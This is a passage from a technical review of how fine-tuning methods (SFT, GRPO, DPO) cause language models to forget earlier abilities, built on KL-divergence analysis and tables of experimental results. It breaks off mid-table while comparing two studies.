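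Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three separate tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software call for a request). Some runs used SFT. Others used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 generated the maths solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the team kept only those that reached the right result.

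They then tested the trained models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training: MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Bad settings can make any method appear to cause forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes and compared the Pareto frontiers. With GRPO, the benchmark scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, even when the gain on the new task was small.

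Across both methods, forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a much smaller network.

### Which direction of KL predicts forgetting

Forgetting tracked the KL divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π), which weights each answer by its probability under the starting checkpoint π₀. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning, KL(π ‖ π₀), instead weights answers by their probability under the trained model π.

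The two KL divergences differ most when a model almost stops giving an answer it used to give often. Suppose the starting checkpoint gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained model gives the second only once in a thousand. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is then 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as the second answer becomes rarer. KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.69 nats and can hardly rise further, because it gives almost no weight to an answer the trained model rarely gives.

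*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a reason for forgetting to follow the first direction. Suppose the starting checkpoint has learned an old task so well that its probabilities match the true ones. Its average loss on that task is −Σ π₀ log π₀. After further training the loss is −Σ π₀ log π, because the true probabilities are the same but the model's have changed. The increase is

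Σ π₀ log π₀ − Σ π₀ log π = KL(π₀ ‖ π)

so the forgetting, measured as loss, is exactly the KL divergence on the old task's prompts.

For accuracy, and any other score between 0 and 1, there is a ceiling instead of an equality. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, proved that

fall in the old score ≤ √( KL(π₀ ‖ π) / 2 )

with the KL divergence taken over whole answers to the old task's prompts. The proof rests on Pinsker's inequality, which also sets the minimum drift for a gain. A drift of 0.02 nats on an old task can therefore cost at most 10 points.

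Both results concern drift on the old task's prompts, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift on the new task's prompts because a language model has too many old tasks to check. Luo and colleagues point out that drift on the new prompts can stand in for drift on the old ones only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. For example, a model could drift a long way on chemistry questions but hardly at all on requests for poems.

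### The toy experiment and its ideal labels

Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues ran their most thorough test on a three-layer network that classifies images. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. When the network was shown a digit, any answer of the same parity was correct, so it could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. This made many output distributions equally accurate, just as many texts can correctly answer one question.

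They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded the network for answering with any digit of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

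Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than SFT at the same accuracy, and the two SFT versions had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting. But all of them fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the digits. KL in the opposite direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. For measures of how far the weights had moved, R² was only 0.34 to 0.58.

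If drift is what matters, SFT with the right labels should forget even less than reinforcement learning. To test this, the team calculated the labels that would make the network perfectly accurate while keeping it as close as possible to its starting probabilities. The solution is to drop the wrong digits and rescale the rest. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each even digit 16% and each odd digit 4%. The ideal labels give each even digit 20%. Measured as KL(π ‖ π₀), learning them takes log(0.20/0.16), or 0.22 nats. Learning to call the picture 0 every time takes log(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats. (In the other direction both figures would be infinite, because a perfect network gives no probability to digits it once allowed. Real networks never get quite that far.)

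SFT on the ideal labels retained more than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In the toy setting, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned, not the algorithm used to train it. Chen and colleagues found something similar in language models, where SFT on answers generated during GRPO training gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot only slightly more.

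### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and makes the correct ones more probable. If the model is right with probability p, throwing away its wrong answers leaves its own distribution over right answers, which can be written π_S. For any distribution q that contains only right answers,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π_S) + log(1/p)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only if q equals π_S. So among distributions that always give a right answer, the closest to the current model is π_S, the model's own distribution over right answers.

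Shenfeld and colleagues extend this step to a whole training run. They prove that on-policy updates end at the perfect model nearest to the starting checkpoint, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also uses KL(π ‖ π₀), which was not quite the best predictor of forgetting. It explains why on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model, but doesn't guarantee that a particular run will.

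SFT on outside answers has no such tendency. Suppose a checkpoint solves a maths problem 40% of the time, and another model's 300-token solution has a log-probability of −300 under that checkpoint. The checkpoint would drift by log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, if it learned to always give one of its own correct answers, but by 300 nats if it learned to always reproduce the other model's solution word for word.

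Unlike SFT, GRPO also makes wrong answers less probable. To separate this effect from that of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers both reached high accuracy with little drift. SFT and SimPO drifted further and forgot more, even though SimPO also learned from wrong answers. The advantage therefore came from on-policy data. The SimPO pairs came from outside models, so preference training on a fixed public dataset may behave more like SFT than like reinforcement learning.

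The KL penalty does not explain the advantage either. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused about as little forgetting without the penalty as with it, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

They also explain how SFT forgets with a simple picture in which the model's probability is split into two heaps, one for old abilities and one for the new task. SFT trains only on examples from the new heap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the best fit to those examples alone puts no probability on the old heap, even if the model could represent both perfectly. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the model's overlap with the old heap had fallen by 0.12 (on a scale from 0 to 1) by the time it learned the new one through SFT, while reinforcement learning left the old heap largely intact. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting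 when the new task was further from what the model already produced.

### How well the law holds in other experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the link between drift and forgetting on 18 models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately on each of three tasks, using three methods: SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers, SFT on correct answers the starting model had written, and GRPO. The correlation between drift, measured as KL(π₀ ‖ π), and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line therefore explains 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted.

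Pooling different tasks accounts for some of the gap. SFT models drifted by 3 to 61 nats on IFEval and MMLU but by about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown, a number puzzle, without a matching increase in forgetting. Taking the logarithm of drift raises the correlation to about 0.62. GRPO always had the least drift and the least forgetting, but in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model that drifted further forgot less.

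Later tests of the law gave mixed results. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as fine-tuned models drifted further from their starting point. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained two instruct checkpoints on new documents and calculated eight correlations between drift and forgetting. Five were positive and three negative, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54. Each used only six models, and with so few a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results neither confirm nor refute the law.

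Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, although it had drifted further from the original. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model had relied on for the task, against 52% after SFT. But the result comes from a single model, and the team measured drift on the old tasks rather than the new one. The reinforcement learning also started from a model that SFT had already damaged, so it may have repaired some of the loss.

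Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting either. Luo and colleagues trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks, one after another, and the models trained with standard reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks badly. Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting, and it slowed learning. In experiments on robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy training avoided forgetting only when combined with LoRA and a large pretrained model.

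Drift on the new task thus distinguishes heavy SFT from reinforcement learning quite reliably, but it is a poor way to choose between two SFT runs.

### Forgetting at a lower learning rate

To test how much of SFT's forgetting comes from outside answers and how much from training too aggressively, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of Chen and colleagues' SFT experiments with the learning rate in the released training script. They then changed only the learning rate and batch size. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on other tests, where a negative loss is an improvement.

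| Checkpoint and training task | SFT, high rate | SFT, low rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

For the 8B model on MMLU, the 33-point loss disappeared and the gain grew. The training answers were the same, so their source cannot have been the only cause of the loss.

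Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, and found that the model then learned too little from SFT, even with more passes through the data. Their result may differ from that of Joshi and colleagues because their test used the model's own answers, or because of the batch size. Joshi and colleagues cut the batch from 128 examples to 16 for the 8B model on MMLU, which gives eight times as many updates per pass. The original learning rate is also in some doubt, because the appendix of *Retaining by Doing* gives a rate for the 8B models ten times lower than the one Joshi and colleagues took from the script.

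On-policy data still had an advantage in some cases. At the 1B size, GRPO caused less forgetting than the gentler SFT on both tasks. Joshi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bar exam questions, using either SFT or an on-policy method in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that is given the example answer. At the best balance of gain and loss, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The two methods were about equal on science questions and tool use.

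These results are compatible with a link between drift and forgetting, since a gentler run probably drifts less, but Joshi and colleagues did not measure KL. The results contradict the idea that off-policy SFT necessarily causes severe forgetting. This criticism applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, because it covered a range of learning rates and used only the best trade-offs.

Joshi and colleagues measured the size of the weight changes in several ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. This fits the toy experiment and weakens the explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), which attributes the damage that SFT does after reinforcement learning to SFT's much larger weight updates. Whatever its cause, that damage matters for any instruct checkpoint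 that has already gone through reinforcement learning.

### Skills from post-training are the most fragile

The abilities that the maker added last seem to be most at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned four post-trained models on 5,000 invented news-style passages and compared each with its pretrained version. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Pretrained | Instruct | Instruct after fine-tuning |
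|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| IFEval | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

The first three scores, which post-training had raised by more than 22 points each, fell most. The other two hardly changed either time. Across seven tests, the correlation between the post-training gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model and between 0.56 and 0.98 for the other models.

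The correlations look somewhat stronger than they should because both differences use the same instruct score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction. But an error of a few points could not produce losses of 15 and 25 points. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In one case this helped, as Qwen3-8B's score on Big-Bench Hard rose from 47.4 to 53.9, close to its pretrained version's 56.5. The pattern has exceptions, since the same model's score on a harder version of MMLU moved away from the pretrained score.

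Plain documents are an extreme kind of training data for an assistant because, unlike preference pairs and example answers, they contain no requests or replies.

### Training on another model's answers

In 2026, researchers tested how training a model on another model's answers affects skills unrelated to the prompts. They used LoRA to train several instruct checkpoints, including Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and much larger models, on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly did not fall, but some of the trained models did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems than on the easy ones. Removing the few maths questions from the chat data made no difference.

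Each test had only 200 problems, so an unpaired comparison of scores near 75% has a margin of error of about ±8.5 points. MMLU and IFEval scores may therefore have fallen slightly undetected. The researchers considered four explanations for the loss in mathematics.

Imitating a weaker teacher explains only part of the loss. Llama models are poor at mathematics, and their answers did a lot of the damage. But answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both far stronger than the students, also lowered Qwen models' scores. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when the teacher was exactly as good as the student.

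How much ability the student lost was only weakly related to how improbable the teacher's text was under the student. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were even less probable than its chat replies, but training on them did much less harm. This counts against another possible explanation, that learning improbable text does the harm by forcing large, erratic updates.

The researchers trained each student on an equal mix of its own answers and the teacher's, with a label in the system prompt identifying the source. The students did worse in mathematics under the teacher's label but performed as before under their own, so the weights still contained the ability. If training had acted like random noise in the weights, the damage should have appeared under both labels.

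The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the student learns a style of reasoning it uses badly. Qwen models, for instance, normally set out their working with headings and mathematical notation, but stopped doing so after training on Llama's replies. They had practised only the original style during their developers' reinforcement learning.

Several results support this. Opening lines from the original Qwen's answer restored the trained Qwen's performance much faster than they improved a Llama model's, so the lines were not simply giving away the solution. Qwen3-8B, trained on chat replies with its written-out reasoning switched off, lost less when tested with reasoning switched back on. Showing the student examples of the teacher's replies during training, then removing them, prevented the loss in some large models but helped Qwen3-4B less.

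The strongest evidence that the students kept their mathematical ability is how easily the loss could be reversed. The researchers took students that had trained on Llama-3.1-8B's replies and briefly trained them on chat replies the students themselves had written before that training. This usually restored most of the lost performance in mathematics, though a small set of ordinary chat replies could not have taught a model to solve olympiad problems.

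A style mismatch would also explain why the same teacher harms some students more than others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on answers from Qwen3-32B and found much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the teacher's own family. However, only the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned, so it also had more learned in post-training to lose.

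### Lost abilities and abilities no longer elicited

An ability is lost if the weights no longer support it, and unelicited if the model could still use it but no longer does when prompted normally. Both lower a benchmark score by the same amount, and the user gets a wrong answer either way. The difference matters to the person training the model, who has to teach a lost ability again but may need only a different prompt or a short repair run to recover an unelicited one.

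Some of the largest losses look like failures of elicitation. After Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on Countdown puzzles, its win rate on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero. Two passes through 10,000 number puzzles probably did not remove everything the model knew about conversation. It may have treated every request as a puzzle, although nobody tested this by trying to restore the old behaviour.

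The measured loss also depends on the type of test. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice test requires only a single letter or a comparison of probabilities, so it can still detect knowledge after the model's writing has deteriorated. But the two types of test also measured different abilities, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how much knowledge their models lost. Asking the same questions in both formats would help settle this.

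Other evidence suggests that some abilities do disappear, or at least become hard to reach. In the experiments with another model's answers, giving a trained Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap to the original model but did not close it. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem did not reliably restore the original performance. After training that changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models still recovered fully, but Llama-3.3-70B did not.

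Shenfeld and colleagues looked for deeper changes by comparing how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs keep the same neighbours, the model scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, with similar accuracy on the new task. SFT therefore changed more than the format of the answers, though a changed representation can still hold the same knowledge.

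The distinction may also explain why drift predicts forgetting unevenly. KL divergence counts every change in a text's probability, whether or not its meaning or quality has changed. In the 2026 experiments, models that learned to talk like pirates from their own pirate-style answers lost little except on IFEval, which penalizes that style. In contrast, when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, it drifted by only 3 nats but lost 14 points elsewhere.

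## How preference training damages tasks it was not aimed at

Preference training can damage skills that its preference pairs don't cover. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preference pairs about company filings. The model's accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell by 30 points, while its accuracy at copying details out of a filing barely changed. Such damage is possible because training can reduce the DPO loss mainly by making rejected answers less probable, and nothing in the loss controls which outputs gain the probability they lose.

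### What each pair adds to the update

For each preference pair, DPO changes the model's weights in the direction

β × σ(−β × m) × ( ∇ log π(c|x) − ∇ log π(r|x) )

Here m is the reward margin, and ∇ log π(c|x) is the direction that raises the chosen answer's probability fastest. The factor σ(−β × m) is the pair's weight, which shrinks as the margin grows.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, describes the weight as a measure of how incorrectly the model orders the two answers. But this ordering is measured relative to the starting checkpoint, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, even pairs the checkpoint already ranks correctly.

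Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference margin is 20 nats, so the checkpoint already gives the chosen answer about 500 million times the probability of the rejected one. The pair's weight is still 0.27 at a reward margin of 10, and falls to 0.01 only at a margin of 46. By then the gap between the two answers has grown from 20 nats to 66, although the model would almost never have picked the rejected one anyway. Training on such a pair can still improve other answers, as the experiments with pairs of weak answers suggest. But the pair starts with the same weight as one the checkpoint ranks wrongly, so an instruct checkpoint that ranks most pairs correctly can change a lot while learning little.

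The loss also has no natural stopping point, because a wider margin always lowers it if each pair appears with only one label. IPO, the variant with a squared loss, instead aims for a fixed margin of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats when β is 0.1. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that two model families made confident factual errors more often after DPO than after SFT, and attributed this to the unlimited margin. But confident errors also increased after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has no such margin, so the unlimited margin can't be the whole explanation.

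β affects the size of the update in two opposite ways. At a margin of 0, the factor β × σ(−β × m) is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5, so the larger β pushes five times as hard. At a margin of 20 nats the values are 0.012 and 0.00002, and the smaller β pushes about 500 times as hard. Common optimizers rescale each update, which cancels much of the difference at the start. Over a long run, a larger β therefore usually keeps the model closer to its starting point.

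### Why rejected answers move most

A log-probability has a maximum of 0 but no minimum. This matters more for an instruct checkpoint than for a weaker model, because a good checkpoint already assigns high probability to many chosen answers. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a token in the chosen answer and 0.1 to a token in the rejected answer. Raising the chosen token's probability to 1 would widen the margin between their log-probabilities by only 0.11 nats, while cutting the rejected token's probability to 0.001 would widen it by 4.6 nats.

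The gradients are just as lopsided. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so it is nine times as large for a rejected token with probability 0.1 as for a chosen token with probability 0.9. It grows as the rejected token becomes less probable. The pair's weight is supposed to shrink to counteract this, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of image-and-text models, found that it often doesn't shrink enough. For rejected answers that were easy to tell apart from the chosen ones, the loss was already small but the gradient on the rejected answer remained disproportionately large.

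*GAW-PO* (2026) points out that DPO also penalizes every token of the rejected answer equally, even tokens that did not make the answer worse. If a rejected answer calls the wrong software tool but passes it the right company name, training also makes the company name less probable in that position.

Suppressing rejected answers can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) estimated how each half of the DPO gradient affected related tasks outside the training data. The half that suppresses rejected answers hurt those tasks early in training but helped them later, and may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT. Removing it altogether could therefore weaken that generalization.

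### When the chosen answer loses probability too

DPO can make the chosen answer less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same word capitalized differently, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

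For example, suppose one direction in the model's internal state runs from negative to positive, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state towards the positive end, in proportion to the difference between the two words, which is +0.5. Each word's logit then changes by its position multiplied by the size of the move. If the move is four times the difference, or +2, the logit of "Never" falls by 3, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Yes" rises by 2.

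| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.3% |
| Yes | 10% | 86% |

The loss has gone down because "No" is now 46 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes". In a real model, training also adjusts the vectors that represent the words, which pushes the probability of "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

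Razin and colleagues saw this happen. They trained small models to agree or disagree with a statement in one word, then applied DPO to a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did no harm because the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

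For longer answers, their theory predicts more displacement when the two answers have similar internal representations. They measure this with the CHES score:

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the model's internal states across the chosen answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop in probability.

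This is a particular risk for instruct checkpoints, because their answers to the same prompt are often alike. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model and marked refusals as better than non-refusals. For over 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests.

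The models had only refusing to learn, yet they refused less often after training. All the pairs were on-policy, so sampling from the model being trained does not prevent damage when the two samples in a pair are nearly the same. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers prevented the drop in refusals.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a related problem, the squeezing effect, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When training lowers the probability of one token, the logits of all the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable token therefore gains most, and tokens with intermediate probabilities can become less likely even though training didn't penalize them.

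The table shows one large step (step size 2) that penalizes a single token. That token is D, the least probable, in the middle column and A, the most probable, in the last column.

| Token | Start | After penalizing D | After penalizing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 86.1% | 45.2% |
| B | 25% | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| C | 4% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.2% |

Penalizing D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains 16 points because B and C also become less likely. Penalizing A makes all the alternatives more likely. Rejected answers from people or other models are often improbable under the model being trained, like D. Rejected answers sampled from the model itself are more like A, which is one reason on-policy preference training tends to work better.

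Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, training each on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and various rewordings of both all became less probable. The probability moved to whichever token was already most probable at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a faster rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers.

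A model's most probable tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and making them even more probable can cause repeated phrases. The effect is stronger when the model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few tokens, and it grew when the models had more SFT before DPO. Both findings suggest a higher risk for instruct checkpoints, which have already had a lot of training, although Ren and Sutherland did not test any released ones.

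They also tested the explanation by running SFT on rejected answers as well as chosen ones before DPO, which made the rejected answers more probable. Other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four passes, ChatGPT picked this model's answers over the ordinary version's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

On-policy pairs thus reduce squeezing, but a checkpoint that is already instruction-tuned may produce two nearly identical samples, which increases displacement. The safest pairs have a rejected answer that the model might produce and that differs clearly from the chosen one.

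### One training run with three different outcomes

Yuan measured how a widening margin affects performance on tasks with exact answers, starting with Qwen3.5-4B after SFT on 862 examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote about company filings. The only trainable parameters were LoRA matrices in 8 of the model's 32 layers, which made up 0.034% of the total.

The training set had 549 pairs. In 378, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without the figures and dates. The other 171 pairs were calls to software tools, in which the rejected answer had the right arguments but the wrong tool. The loss combined a DPO term, which used the average log-probability per token, with an SFT term on the chosen answers.

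Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each model on three tasks of 160 questions. For routing, the model had to reply with one of five category labels. For the JSON task, it had to write a tool call in a fixed format, and for extraction, it had to copy a company's ticker, the section and the date from a passage. Only the JSON task resembled any of the training pairs. Before the main runs, Yuan set a 5-point margin for calling a skill preserved.

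| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Extraction passed the equivalence test. The JSON task narrowly failed it, and its interval lies entirely below zero, so the small loss is probably real. Routing got worse with every seed, ending between 48.8% and 76.9%. The average loss over the three tasks is 11 points, but that figure doesn't describe the result on any one of them.

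Yuan wrote the analysis plan after seeing pilot results for two of the eight seeds, and no outside party recorded its date. Analyzing only the other six seeds leads to the same three conclusions.

The routing errors changed during training. The table gives averages over the eight seeds, with the reward margin already multiplied by β = 0.5.

| Reward margin × β | Correct | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
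|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

At a margin of around 3, the models often invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. They did this less later, but they chose the wrong valid label steadily more often. Bad formatting therefore explains at most a third of the final loss.

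Formatting explained an apparent collapse in extraction. At a margin of about 3, average accuracy was 61.6% under a strict scorer, because many answers gave a section as "1" where the key had "Item 1". It was 98.8% when the scorer treated the two as equal. Yuan found the problem in the pilot and fixed the scoring rule before the main runs, which would otherwise have shown a large loss in extraction that had not occurred.

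At least 96% of the reward margin came from rejected answers becoming less probable. The final margin of about 7 corresponds to 14 nats per token, so an average token in a rejected answer became about 1.2 million times less probable than under the starting model. The probabilities of the chosen answers barely changed, probably because of the SFT term. Correct answers on the test tasks still became less probable, with their log-probability falling by 0.15 nats per token in extraction, 1.04 in the JSON task and 1.47 in routing.

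The losses in probability follow the same order as the losses in accuracy but are not proportional to them. The models always wrote their most probable token, so a correct token could lose probability without changing the output until another token became more probable. JSON calls also have a rigid structure that leaves few places for errors. Of the 45 JSON answers that became wrong across all seeds, 35 had the right tool but the wrong ticker. DPO had penalized correct arguments whenever they followed the wrong tool in the training pairs. This may have contributed to the ticker errors, but Yuan did not test it.

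Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a one-word label is least like the long analyses in the preference data. Extraction may also have held up because at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned a company and section that appeared in the training pairs. The two skills that declined, routing and tool calling, were also the most recently trained, since the earlier SFT data included 130 routing examples and 276 tool calls but nothing in the extraction format. This fits the finding that abilities added late in training are the most fragile. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

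The study also does not show that suppressing rejected answers caused the damage. The SFT term trained the model to write long analyses, which could have interfered with one-word replies. Separating these explanations would require one run without the SFT term and another with SFT alone, and Yuan did neither. Yuan measured the losses relative to the fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B, so the released checkpoint might have lost a different amount.

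Even the margin depends on whether the model's weights are compressed when it is measured. Yuan trained with the weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory. With the same LoRA matrices on uncompressed weights, the final margin was about 3 instead of 7. A team therefore cannot use a margin of 3 from this study as a general warning level.

### A wider margin does not mean a better model

Teams often judge whether training is working by the reward margin, or by the share of pairs with a positive margin. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tests whether these measures identify the best model. Pollanen trained three older base models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. He then compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers on 14 short test items, three of them about logic.

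For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between reward margin and the logic score was −0.91, so the models with the widest margins did worst on logic. For Mistral-7B it was +0.27. However, LLaMA's logic score was negative throughout and hardly changed with β. A correlation can be close to −1 even when the differences are tiny, and three test items are weak evidence about reasoning in general.

Mistral's logic score was clearly positive only for β between about 0.008 and 0.012, where it reached at most 0.16. Repeated runs at a nearby β had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so this result could be partly chance. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02.

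Pollanen also tested whether lowering β could undo damage. Five Mistral runs used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Five others used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. The first group averaged +0.29 on the logic score and −0.76 on the format score, while the second averaged −0.12 and −1.02. Pollanen concludes that damage from a higher β persists after β is lowered. But the second group also trained for twice as many steps, and without runs of 400 steps at 0.01 for comparison, the longer training explains the result just as well.

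Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, give broader evidence against relying on preference accuracy. They trained four models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters that had gone through SFT but no preference training. Preference accuracy, measured as how often a model correctly ranked held-out pairs of other models' answers, was always highest at the smallest β, 0.01. Yet with DPO at that setting, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers got worse, and its win rate against its starting version fell from about 45% to 12% over five passes through the data.

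Their results also show that choosing the version with the highest win rate can mean lower general accuracy. Among the DPO versions of the 8B model, the one with the best average on ten general tests scored 59.2% and won 64.0% of comparisons with its starting version. The one with the highest win rate won 64.5% but scored 57.4% on the general tests. Its win rate was half a point higher, well within the noise, while its general accuracy was 1.8 points lower. DPO was the rival to the study's new method, but both of these versions were trained with DPO, so any bias towards the new method matters less here.

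### Why other experiments found almost no damage

Li's runs on Qwen2.5 Instruct models barely lowered scores on general tests at either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They differed from Yuan's in several ways that could explain the small loss.

| | Li | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | The model's own attempts at maths problems | Mostly written by GPT-4o-mini |
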